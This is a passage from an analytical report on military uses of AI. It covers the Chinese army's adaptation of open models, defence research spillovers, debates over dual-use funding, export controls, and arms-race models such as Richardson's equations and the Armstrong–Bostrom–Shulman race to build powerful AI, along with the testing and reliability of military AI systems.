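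Integration means connecting the model to the data and systems it needs. A chatbot that summarises documents needs a server and a folder of documents, while a tool that proposes targets needs live data from radars, satellites and drones, sent over networks that an enemy is trying to jam, and rules about who may see which secrets. The Chinese army hires companies to do this work. Cheung and Lau found that private firms won most of the contracts for tools based on DeepSeek, and one of the largest went to 100 Trust, a hardware company in Shanxi province that has permission to work on classified projects. Private firms are less dominant in AI contracts as a whole, where 11 of the 15 organisations with the most awards were state-owned companies or defence-linked institutes, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*.

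The resulting system then has to be tested. Chinese military researchers report that V3 sometimes produces unstable or dangerous suggestions, including overly aggressive target assignments. They also complain about variable response times, results that are hard to reproduce on a bad network, and tests with too few samples to be convincing. These problems matter far more when a model helps choose targets than when it drafts a memo.

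Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese army published in 2023 and 2024. Most of those they examined had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapon system. One asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests show only what the army wanted, not how far its tools have come, and the short deadlines suggest that it was experimenting. Like the studies of contract awards, this one leaves out secret projects.

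Over a six-month period in 2025, Cheung and Lau found dozens of military procurement documents for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The procurement platform posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these are a tiny share of the total. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters could not verify all of the notices, though Reuters' own search found demand for Huawei chips among military organisations. The Chinese army is trying out civilian language models, but the public record doesn't show that it relies on them in operations.

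An open model spares an army the cost of training, but the army must still pay for data, integration and testing. Armies that already have good records and engineers are best placed to benefit. Adapting a civilian model for office work is also much easier than adapting one for weapons, and counting downloads or adapted models would not show this difference.

### What defence research does for private research

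Supporters of military research often argue that it recovers part of its cost through civilian spin-offs and the private investment it attracts. Government funding could instead displace research that companies would have paid for themselves. Economists call attracting private investment "crowding in" and displacing it "crowding out".

Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested this in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* using two datasets, one on industries in OECD countries (mostly rich economies) and one on French firms. They compared private research spending with earlier government research spending in the same industry or firm.

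Simply comparing public grants with private research would be misleading, because governments may fund industries that are already booming, where private research would rise with or without the grant. The economists therefore looked for changes in public funding that had nothing to do with an industry's prospects. Defence research budgets rise and fall with wars and threats. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, American defence research grew for reasons unrelated to how well aerospace companies were doing. When a national defence research budget grows, industries that have traditionally received a large share, such as aerospace, gain more than industries that have received little. The economists predicted each industry's gain from its traditional share and used that prediction in place of the actual grants.

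The study found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by about 5 to 6 percent, an effect known as crowding in. Suppose companies in an industry spend 100 million on research and the government spends 20 million. If the government adds 2 million, the companies add 5 to 6 million of their own. Private research also rose in the same industry in other countries, so some of the benefit went abroad. Productivity also grew faster, though the gain was modest.

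This is good evidence that defence research can stimulate private research, but it is a poor basis for forecasts about AI. Industry invested roughly $250 billion in AI in 2024. If a government raised its AI research budget from $1 billion to $1.1 billion and the same percentages applied, companies would invest at least 5% more, or $12.5 billion. It's hard to believe that an extra $100 million could have that effect. The estimate comes from industries and years in which public money was a larger part of the total, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold in a field where private money far exceeds public money.

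Another difficulty is that companies can respond to a grant with more research only if they can hire researchers and buy equipment, and in AI both skilled people and advanced chips are scarce. A new defence programme may bid up wages and chip prices, or take people and chips from civilian work such as a hospital project, in which case spending rises faster than the amount of research. Secrecy would also reduce civilian spin-offs, because companies can't build on results they aren't allowed to see.

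The study estimates what happens when public research funding rises because of defence, but it doesn't show that defence is the best way to spend the money. A government that wanted private AI research could fund civilian AI directly, and might get as much or more for its money. The spillovers are a reason to consider defence research less wasteful than its price suggests, but they don't show whether a country needs the weapons.

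### Whether civilian AI funding is military funding

If armies can adapt civilian models, critics have a reason to regard the much larger civilian budgets as military budgets in disguise. The argument has four premises:

1. Public money for civilian AI produces better models, chips and trained people.
2. Armed forces can turn these to military use at little extra cost.
3. Governments know this when they pay.
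4. Anyone who knowingly pays for something that an army will use is funding the army.

Civilian AI can be adapted for military use at low cost, but only for some tasks. Civilian products for translation and document search need little change, while for target recognition in combat, most of the work lies in adapting the model after it has been downloaded.

Governments differ in how much they know about military uses of the civilian research they fund, and in whether they intend them. South Korea's ministries have openly planned a defence version of the national language models they subsidise, and Chinese policy has promoted such transfers for years. Germany may be moving in the same direction. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (2025) reports that a government-appointed expert commission advised reconsidering the strict separation of civilian and military research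 and ending it where appropriate. The coalition agreement of the government that took office in 2025 then promised to remove obstacles to dual-use research. The paper opposes this and calls for a stronger separation, partly through civil clauses, by which universities commit themselves to peaceful research.

Threats can also shift research without any change in the law. *Shifting Research Funding Priorities under Geopolitical Pressure* (2026) scored Estonian research by how close its meaning was to dual-use themes. The score rose after 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, and peaked in 2019. But it had also been high before 2004, and a score based on wording may rise when applicants describe old work in new terms.

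The last premise is the main problem. Armies use databases, operating systems, weather models and error-correcting codes, and everyone who funds research on these knows it. If that knowledge is enough to make the research military, then so is nearly all computing research and much of mathematics. The word "military" would no longer distinguish a missile guidance programme from a course in linear algebra. By the same reasoning, DARPA's networking budget was civilian funding, because DARPA knew that civilians would use better computer networks.

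A critic could accept this and object to nearly all computing research, but few do. A more promising reply is that AI helps armies far more than databases do, and that the size of the contribution matters. This is reasonable, but it means judging each project by how much it added to what an army could have done without it, rather than reaching a general verdict.

Three facts help to show how far a civilian AI project supports the military: who set its goals, how much work remains before soldiers can use the result, and whether the armed forces had an alternative. A project that accepts a defence ministry's requirements is partly military even if a science ministry pays for it. A civilian grant for another small chatbot adds almost nothing to military capability, because any army can already download a similar one. A national model can matter more in South Korea, where the armed forces may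 not want to depend on a Chinese model or an American company's permission.

By this standard, South Korea's funding for frontier models is civilian with a possible military share, while its free public chatbot has a much weaker military connection. Researchers who refuse to take part in weapons work can use the same facts to set their own limits, though some will be stricter than this standard.

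### Export rules

Export rules can restrict items, knowledge or both. The European Union (2021) regulation on dual-use exports also applies when someone sends controlled software or technology abroad electronically, so a researcher in Lyon may need a licence to email controlled, unpublished code to a colleague in São Paulo. American and European rules generally exempt public material, so the researcher can send the same code without a licence once it is published.

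The exemption protects open science, but it also makes these rules nearly useless against the adaptation of open models. A company may need permission to sell its model weights privately to one foreign university, yet may not need it to release them to the entire world. The rules hinder research while it is unfinished, which is when researchers most need to exchange drafts and code. Some will publish early to avoid the paperwork, and others will avoid foreign partners.

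Chips are easier to control than models because they can't be copied electronically. CSET points out that DeepSeek and other Chinese developers used American-designed processors to train many of the models that the Chinese army wants. Restricting those processors affects the training of new models, but anyone can still use existing open models without training their own. The restrictions also deprive Chinese scientists with no military connection of the computing power they need for medical or climate research, which probably harms science more than any other control discussed here.

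China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026, when its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The bans would cover software that writes and disguises malicious code for attacks on critical systems, and high-performance AI agents for sensitive settings such as defence. They would also cover models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", the most sensitive category.

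Large models would need a licence if they pass any of three thresholds: 10^26 calculations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten by measures such as performance, usage or safety. No released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about 2×10^25 calculations, a fifth of the limit. Four models, including Kimi K3, exceeded two trillion parameters. Alibaba plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), so more will follow. The top-ten rule is the vaguest, because rankings disagree and the draft doesn't say who would decide.

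The draft would exempt technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. New open-source exports could get automatic licences, which China's commerce ministry said would in practice go through as soon as the exporter files. Customers abroad could use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface without an export licence, but installing it on infrastructure abroad would need one.

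A foreign army could therefore still download an open Chinese model and adapt it. The draft would do more to stop private sales of weights, training methods and whole companies. Among other things, exporters must now register a change of control to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects this requirement with Meta's attempt to buy Manus, a start-up that had moved from China to Singapore. Chinese authorities reversed the deal. The ministry cites safety and says it wants to keep AI under human control. Both aims may be sincere, but the rules as drafted protect commercial secrets better than they prevent military use.

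Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) points out that China's AI technology list is not legally part of its dual-use control system. In the same week, China announced new dual-use controls on drone-related items, which took effect on 18 November. The AI controls were still a draft when the comment period ended on 15 November, except for a duty to register exports of the listed technologies, which took effect immediately.

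The draft immediately creates uncertainty for open science, because exporters have to judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, and ChinaTalk suggests these may include open releases. Developers also have a reason to publish large models before the rule is final, which would give armies more models to download. Laboratories might later have to keep records, since they would need to know whether their training data included sensitive Chinese data. The damage to science would be much greater if regulators refused or delayed the automatic licences, because researchers worldwide now build on Chinese open models.

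### Licences, screening and limits on publication

A developer can forbid military use in a model's licence, as Meta's terms for Llama did in 2024. The ChatBIT researchers used Llama anyway, and Meta told Reuters that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, notes that such bans are hard to enforce once a model is public, because users can modify it beyond its original purpose. Meta couldn't switch off a copy on a computer in Beijing, and a lawsuit there against a military institute would have had little chance of success.

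Licence terms work better against companies that have a reputation to protect and can easily be taken to court. Licensors can also apply them selectively, as Meta did when it opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors within days of the Reuters story. DeepSeek's R1 has a permissive licence with no military restriction. Military restrictions do little harm to open science, because most researchers never work on anything close to the forbidden uses, though vague wording can make a university's lawyers nervous about harmless work in areas such as radar.

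Universities and funders can check a foreign institution or visitor for military ties before sharing unpublished work. Such checks would not have stopped ChatBIT's developers from downloading the model they built on, which they could do without a Western partner. Such checks can also miss people involved in military projects. Alongside the military institutes, the ChatBIT team included people from Minzu University, which specialises in studying China's ethnic groups and would look harmless on most screening lists. Some Chinese research institutions without well-documented defence links bid for and win military AI contracts, according to the summary of CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*.

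Screening makes more sense for things that can't be freely downloaded, such as sensor data, test ranges and months of training beside an expert. Even there it can turn into suspicion of anyone with a Chinese passport. Science then loses good students and collaborators, and the host country may lose people who would have stayed. Checking the project and the partner's role in it takes more effort than checking a name, but does less damage.

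The most direct control is to publish less. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compares AI with cryptography, which also consists of algorithms that run on ordinary computers, has many legitimate uses, and can protect as well as harm. That precedent is discouraging for strict limits. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until the 1990s, then gave up most of the restrictions as the methods spread. Large AI models are easier to restrict in one respect, because training a new one takes a great deal of money and hardware. Withholding a model's weights can therefore delay others, though withholding a simple idea usually has little effect.

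Secrecy does serious harm to science because other researchers can't check a result, find its flaws or build on it. Independent experts also can't test a model's safety as thoroughly without its weights. A rule that restricted everything with a military use would shut down most AI publishing, so a sensible rule has to restrict only work whose misuse is foreseeable and would be grave.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* proposes more narrowly that developers who discover a dangerous ability report it early to government agencies and others who can prepare defences. Researchers could still publish the robot controller and the recognition method as usual, without such a report. The developers of a language model that could hack into power stations would first warn the operators and give them time to repair the software.

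## Whether state funding drives an AI arms race

Governments often justify funding military AI by pointing out that a rival is funding it too. Critics reply that this is how arms races start. In an arms race, rivals increase their military effort faster than usual in response to each other. To show that one is under way, critics have to show both that the increase is unusually fast and that the rivalry is causing it.

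### How an arms race differs from other build-ups

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace defined an arms race as "simultaneous abnormal rates of growth in the military outlays of two or more nations". The growth must come from military competition rather than domestic causes, and the countries must be roughly comparable in strength. As Scharre explains in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and arms race growth at above 10 percent, sometimes as high as 20 or 25. Other scholars use different thresholds or none.

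South Korea's approved defence budget for 2027 grows by 7.3 percent, which is below Wallace's threshold even before subtracting inflation. Its budget for AI and uncrewed systems grows by 45.2 percent, but this budget is less than 1 percent of the total, so its growth has little effect on the whole. Congress has not passed a full American budget for 2027, so nobody can calculate the American growth rate yet.

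Ordinary modernisation means replacing old equipment with better equipment. Seoul has asked to raise spending on the border guard system tenfold, but an army that wants cameras to make up for a shortage of soldiers would want them whatever North Korea spent. Even modernisation aimed at a rival isn't a race, by Wallace's definition, if spending grows at its usual pace.

Companies compete for customers, and governments may subsidise them to support jobs and exports. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that profit drives most AI development and that the leading companies are not building weapons. It suggests that revenue and market share are the most reliable measures of success in this commercial competition.

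A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced it to the lack of any authority above the competing groups. Each group gathers power to protect itself, which frightens the others into preparing for the worst. Suppose South Korea buys drones only to watch its border. North Korean officers see that the drones could also find targets for an attack, so they buy jammers and drones of their own, although neither side wanted a war.

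A security dilemma can arise even when budgets stay flat, for example when a software update lets existing drones choose targets. An arms race can also happen without a security dilemma. If one state plans to attack, its neighbour is right to fear it, and there is no misunderstanding to clear up.

Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues that "arms race" is the wrong term for competition in AI, because AI is not itself a weapon and armed forces spend little on it. One estimate put American spending on defence AI research at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1 percent. He prefers the term "adoption competition", in which whoever learns to use the technology best wins.

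The 2027 request is a harder case for Scharre, because the $58.5 billion for AI and military networks is about 4 percent of the $1.45 trillion total. But $46 billion of that depended on a budget bill that never passed, and the remaining $12.5 billion is 1.1 percent of the regular request, so his description of the spending still holds. Spending may be the wrong thing to measure, though, because software costs little to copy and private investors have paid for most of the research. Two armies could compete fiercely to automate their targeting without either budget growing much. Scharre accepts that such competition is dangerous, whatever people call it.

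### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson was a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit in the First World War and began there to describe the causes of war mathematically. His model has two equations, one for each country:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

- x and y are the two countries' levels of arms, often measured by military spending.
- dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which those levels change over time.
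- k and l are the reaction rates: how strongly each country responds to the other's arms.
- a and b are the brakes: how strongly the cost of a country's own arms holds it back.
- g and h are grievances. According to Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, positive values stand for ill will that would remain even if both countries had no arms, and negative values stand for good will.

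Suppose two identical countries each have a brake of 0.5 and a grievance of 1. If both reaction rates are 0.3, arms stop growing at a level of 5 each. At that level, each country adds 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 in response to its rival and 1 out of grievance, which balances the 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 it cuts because of the cost. If the reaction rates rise by half, to 0.45, arms settle at 20 each, four times the earlier level. At 0.5, arms never settle and grow by a constant amount each year. Above 0.5, they grow faster and faster.

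In general, a stable level requires the product of the two brakes, ab, to exceed the product of the two reaction rates, kl. In the example, ab is 0.25, while kl is 0.09 in the first case and just over 0.20 in the second. One very anxious country need not cause a runaway race if the other is calm, because the reaction rates matter only through their product.

Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three countries may be unstable together even if each pair is stable. For example, if a country has a reaction rate of 0.3 to each of two rivals, its total reaction is 0.6, which exceeds its brake of 0.5. This matters for AI because the United States, China and Russia all watch one another.

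Delay can also destabilise the model. In *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, Faria and Martynyuk (2026) study a version in which countries react to past arms levels, because intelligence, parliamentary debate and factory construction take time. They calculate the longest delay before a stable pair becomes unstable, and find that an earlier researcher had put it three times too high. For the pair with reaction rates of 0.3, their formula gives just under two years if the rates are yearly. With a longer delay, the countries overcorrect by building in response to leads their rivals no longer have, and the swings in arms levels grow.

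That result depends on the assumption that countries are as slow to notice their own arms as their rival's. This is questionable, because finance ministries usually know what their own army costs long before they know what a foreign army has bought. If each country reacted late to its rival but immediately to its own costs, the same pair would stay stable however long the delay.

### Why AI budgets don't fit the model well

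Richardson tested his model on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, which grew exponentially, as the model allows. Smith explains that such a fit proves little, because each country's arms industry or a shared fear of a third country can also make spending grow exponentially. Researchers can also choose among so many measures, periods and control variables that they can usually find a combination that confirms what they already believed. India and Pakistan were among the better fits. Their spending followed a stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

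AI budgets have all these problems and a much shorter history. A race that will level off looks almost the same in its first years as one that won't. Suppose the two countries in the example start with no arms. After three years, each has 2.8 units if the reaction rates are 0.45 and 3.2 units if they are 0.55. Each country's arms will level off at 20 units in the first case and keep growing in the second, but after three years the two cases differ by only about 16 percent. South Korea's two figures for AI and uncrewed systems in 2026 differ by 46 percent, so a change of accounting could easily hide the difference between a stable race and a runaway one.

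Outsiders have no official yearly totals for Russian or Chinese AI spending to put into the equations. Even perfect spending figures would not measure countries' capabilities.

Richardson wrote that his equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think", and in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951) he calls such a treatment a caricature. For AI, the model is mainly useful for showing which facts matter: how strongly governments react, what holds them back, and how much they distrust each other before anyone has bought a weapon.

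### Trading caution for speed

In Richardson's model, countries compete over quantity. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models rivals who compete to finish first and can gain time by being less careful. They are racing to build the first extremely powerful AI, which the paper assumes will be transformative, but according to the paper the model also applies to other technology races with a large prize for the winner.

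Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses a level of caution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its ability minus its caution, and the highest score wins. If the winner's caution is 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working safely and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

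The table shows the probability of a disaster, calculated from the paper's formulas. The calculation assumes that differences in ability can count for up to twice as much as giving up all caution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
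| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make these outcomes worse, and, more surprisingly, so can more information. A team that knows nothing about anyone's ability, including its own, can't tell whether a small cut in caution would win the race, and with two teams the cut isn't worth the danger. Once everyone's ability is public, the leader can see how close its rival is. If it leads by 0.3 and enmity is 1, it can keep its caution no higher than 0.3, because above that the rival would gain by overtaking it. The risk of disaster is then 70 percent. Halving the enmity lets the leader keep its caution at 0.6. But where enmity is low and ability matters little, public knowledge of ability can be safer than private knowledge.

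The information in this model is about ability, so the model doesn't show that telling a rival how carefully one tests would do harm. The model also has a single prize, whereas armies buy many AI systems over many years and can withdraw one that fails. It doesn't include state funding, but its logic implies that paying for one more competing project would usually add risk and merging two projects would usually reduce it.

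### Do rivals respond to each other's funding?

The case against state funding has three premises:

1. Rivals respond to each other's funding for military AI.
2. Their response makes AI less safe or war more likely.
3. Less state funding would slow this down.

Governments say they are responding to rivals. In Sputnik's *Russian Military's AI Integration Work Is Tit-for-Tat Response to NATO's Experiments*, the military analyst Alexei Leonkov argues that Western countries are testing and refining military AI against Russia in Ukraine, with systems from companies such as Palantir and Anthropic. According to UA.News' *W Dumie Państwowej Federacji Rosyjskiej wezwano do przygotowań do wojny*, Aleksandr Sidyakin, who chairs a committee on digital development in the Russian parliament, expects AI to be used widely in the next war, with very little human involvement, and wants Russia to develop its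 own technology.

Neither Leonkov nor Shcherbinin mentions a foreign budget. Leonkov is talking about weapons in a war that Russia is already fighting, which would give it reason to build better drones even if NATO countries cut their research spending. State media also have an interest in presenting Russian programmes as defensive. Shcherbinin, a deputy defence minister, dismisses much of what American companies say about AI in combat as marketing, which would be odd if he saw their AI as a threat that demanded a response.

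North Korea has made a series of claims about AI weapons. In September 2025 Kim Jong Un watched attack drones called Kumsong destroy mock American vehicles and ordered officials to prioritise AI. The South Korean lawmaker Yoo Yong-won thought the drones might have simple AI that recognises shapes. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea tests new suicide drone weapons, some possibly AI-powered* (2025) connects the order with drone attacks in Ukraine, where Kim had reportedly sent more than 10,000 troops to support Russia.

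In May 2026 North Korea claimed to have AI-guided cruise missiles with a range of 100 kilometres for units near the South Korean border. UNIAN reported that Hong Min of the Korea Institute for National Unification thought this probably meant an upgraded digital guidance system with automatic target recognition, but that he said nobody could verify how sophisticated it was. Kim Jong Un's sister, Kim Yo Jong, later claimed that missiles tested on 3 October used AI.

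Two weeks later, North Korea said it had tested the Zam-2.0, a high-speed torpedo that supposedly uses AI to detect targets and steer. Associated Press' *North Korea says it tested new torpedo system with AI capabilities* (2026) notes that the state news agency KCNA didn't explain what it meant by AI. Experts think North Korea is probably improving its guidance software but doubt that its weapons can choose their own targets. Lim Eul-chul of Kyungnam University suggested in Yeni Şafak's *North Korea tests AI-assisted torpedo system* that AI could help a torpedo distinguish ships from decoys. Another expert pointed out that a torpedo this fast is very loud and therefore easier to detect.

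At the end of October Kim attended a display of drones, cruise missiles and rocket launchers and called for "absolute superiority" in drone technology, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's Kim urges drone dominance, greater military AI use* (2026). Three days later President Lee told South Korea's parliament that he wanted a "smart, elite force" that combines soldiers with AI, robots and drones.

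The dates don't support reading these events as moves and countermoves. Seoul proposed its 2027 budget in September 2026, a year after Kim gave AI priority. KCNA says engineers developed the torpedo's propulsion through more than 180 tests over five years. Reuters' *North Korea tests new AI-equipped torpedo* reports that KCNA called the test routine. According to Sputnik's Chinese-language report on the October display, Kim's reason for seeking superiority in drones was the changing nature of modern war. Earlier South Korean spending may have influenced him, but none of these statements mentions it.

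Hypersonic missiles are a closer match. South Korea tested a missile days after North Korea did, and North Korea soon suggested that the South's had failed to reach hypersonic speed. But such a missile takes more than a week to develop, so the North's test could have influenced the timing or publicity of the South's test, but hardly the decision to build the weapon.

North Korea also has limited means to race. Kim Sang-bae, in *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, writes that it lacks advanced chips, data and electricity, and reportedly relies on older processors and consumer graphics cards for tasks such as analysing images and tracking targets. He still considers the threat serious, because modest AI can do a lot of damage when added to existing drones, missiles and hacking operations. South Korea had hoped its lead in AI would help offset the North's nuclear weapons, but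 he thinks this hope is weakening. If Seoul concludes that it needs a larger lead, North Korea's claims about its AI could raise South Korean spending whether or not they are true.

American officials often refer to China. At a Senate hearing in May 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called China the main adversary and estimated that the United States led in AI by six to twelve months, a lead he wanted to extend, according to The Cipher Brief. A country that is behind can also point to its rival to ask for money to catch up. Because competition with a rival can justify more spending whichever country is ahead, officials' references to China are poor evidence that China's progress caused the spending.

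Appeals to China also serve domestic aims. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Senator Ted Cruz citing the race with China to argue against European-style regulation, and a technology lobbyist citing it to argue against state laws. Neither was discussing weapons. In Richardson's terms, the Pentagon's $102.5 billion request shows how strongly the administration wants to react, and Congress's failure to approve any of it shows the restraint on spending.

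Some scholars reject outright the idea that countries arm in reaction to each other. Smith quotes the peace researcher Dieter Senghaas, who considered it "at least highly dubious" and thought each country's arms policy followed its own internal logic. South Korea fits this view quite well. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Lee justified his AI and chip spending mainly by the need for economic growth. The defence ministry is short of conscripts, and some of the pressure for a larger defence budget comes from an ally, the United States.

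Armies respond to what they see rivals use in war, but there is much less evidence that one government's AI budget causes another's to grow. The claim about budgets would be better supported if researchers could find a case in which one country unexpectedly changed its AI spending and a rival then departed from its existing plans.

### Does the response make AI less safe?

The clearest example of haste leading to accidents is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Scharre recounts that four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

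But the programme manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor. State funding can evidently reduce safety even without an arms race, if a programme has to show progress by a certain date to keep its money. Letting a programme miss a deadline without losing its funds may therefore be a less drastic remedy than cutting the budget.

Slow bureaucracies can still take shortcuts. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from conception to its first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before the first test flight. A military can likewise spend a decade deciding to buy an AI system and then rush the testing.

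There is direct evidence that rivalry affects attitudes to AI safety. Hegseth justified tolerating imperfect alignment by saying that military AI will be a race in which speed wins. At the Senate hearing, Michael said the policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of what adversaries could do, but also because of technical progress and lessons from Iran. An update could tighten the rules or loosen them. His statement shows that rivalry influences the rules, but not that it has made any system less safe.

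Rivalry makes shortcuts more tempting, but institutions can resist them. Armies have their own reasons to be careful, since a weapon that fails or hits their own troops is useless to them. South Korea rejected the AI border equipment that failed its tests, even though North Korea was boasting about AI weapons at the time.

Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race can start one. Each country treats the other's investment as a sign of hostility and invests more, which the other then takes as proof. Richardson's model illustrates the possible effect. With reaction rates of 0.45, doubling the grievances from 1 to 2 doubles the final level of arms from 20 to 40, although neither country reacts more quickly. The example shows why distrust matters most when a race is already close to growing without limit, but it doesn't show that speeches have such an effect.

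### Deterrence and the risk of war

Richardson wrote in 1951 that the world had seen only three great arms races. Two had ended in war, in 1914 and 1939. The third, between the United States and the Soviet Union, was still going on, and later ended without the two fighting each other directly. Richardson himself said that three cases were too few for statistics, and he knew of wars that no arms race had preceded. Countries that expect to fight also tend to arm first, so the same hostility may cause both the build-up and the war.

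Defenders of military spending argue that weapons can prevent wars by making an attack look hopeless. Kim Jong Un says only strength can guarantee peace, and many of his enemies would agree. Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser, who pointed out that making a rival less secure isn't always bad, because it may discourage aggression, and that a state may sensibly arm even if it knows its rival will respond. If South Korea faced an enemy that would attack whenever it saw an advantage, restraint would make war more likely.

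State funding is less likely to drive an arms race for some weapons than for others. *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that the security dilemma is less severe when defending is easier than attacking, and when states can tell defensive equipment from offensive. Fixed border sensors can't be used to invade, and money to protect military sites from drones is less threatening than money for attack drones. Target recognition is harder to judge because the same software can help a drone guard a base or lead an assault, and satellite photographs can't show what software is installed.

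Deterrence also requires the enemy to know about the weapon and believe in it. Scharre told Rodriguez that countries can count tanks and aircraft, but have no good way to know whose drone software is better without fighting. Two governments may therefore both think they would win. Countries also have an incentive to exaggerate, because claims to have AI weapons are easy to make and hard to check. A cautious neighbour may spend money in response.

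AI may make war less likely in other ways. Better surveillance makes surprise attacks harder to prepare, and drones over the front in Ukraine make it difficult for either side to gather troops for an assault. Scharre thinks AI could make war either more or less likely overall. How AI affects decisions during a crisis is a separate question from whether countries should buy it.

### The danger of holding back alone

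The third premise is that less state funding would slow the competition. Whether it would depends on which spending is cut. Cutting a science ministry's grants would hardly slow the private companies whose models armies adapt. Cutting the money for connecting models to drones, radars and command systems would have more effect, because few civilian customers would pay for that work. Cutting the testing budget would leave the weapons in place and make them more dangerous.

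A country that slows its AI development may slow its rivals too. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI knowledge spreads quickly, so the leader's progress helps its followers. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. Michael similarly complained at the Senate hearing that China was cheaply copying American models. But Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that some leads last. Leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and practical experience that are hard to copy. Fielding thousands of reliable drones may be more like these cases than like releasing a chatbot.

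The usual objection to restraint is that a rival will exploit it. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would have spent a lot of money for nothing. The memo therefore favoured building, but Jervis noticed that it never mentioned that neither side might build.

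American debates about AI often have the same gap. Vice President Vance has warned that if the United States paused AI development to deal with safety, Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. He compares racing with losing, but not with an agreement in which both countries slow down. The memo was right, however, that an agreement only one side keeps can be worse than no agreement.

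Richardson's equations suggest what a country could achieve by holding back alone. The two countries with reaction rates of 0.45 end up with 20 units of arms each. If one lowers its reaction rate to 0.3 and the other changes nothing, the first settles at about 7 units and the second at about 8.3. Both then have less than half as many arms as before, and the restrained country has 84 percent as many as its rival. If the first country stops reacting altogether, it ends up with 2 units and its rival with 3.8, nearly twice as many. In this example, moderate restraint is a much better choice than complete restraint.

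The calculation assumes that the rival arms out of fear and will arm less when the threat shrinks. A rival that wants to conquer would keep building, and the equations do not model a decision to attack. Jervis argues that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm. South Korea would risk a great deal by giving up its defences against drones. At least in peacetime, the United States would risk very little by taking another six months to test software that recommends targets.

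Scharre wants governments to pay for better testing, be open about their testing procedures, and stop describing the competition as an arms race. He doesn't ask any country to disarm alone. He thinks spending on testing is a more convincing signal than a speech because it costs money. It would also make a country's own weapons more reliable, so the country would benefit even if its rivals ignored the signal. A government can also publish how it tests its software without publishing how good the software is. That avoids telling rivals about its lead, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, such information raises the risk of disaster.

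## Reliability and escalation when AI is used in war

More money for testing, which Scharre recommends, helps only if the tests resemble war. A system can pass every laboratory trial and still fail at the front because conditions are unfamiliar, the enemy tries to fool it, or its supplier has changed the software since the last test. Commanders may also trust its output too much, or let it speed up decisions that ought to be slow.

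### Why a tested system can still fail

Test and evaluation checks whether a system works as required, both before and after it enters service. Engineers developed the methods on aircraft, missiles and vehicles, which behave predictably under the same conditions. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) explain in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning systems lack this predictability. Engineers struggle to prove mathematically how such software will behave, so they rely on simulations and field trials, which show only part of how it behaves. When the software fails, they often can't tell why.

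A target recogniser trained on pictures of clean, intact vehicles may miss muddy or damaged ones at the front. Testers won't discover this in the laboratory if their test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures.

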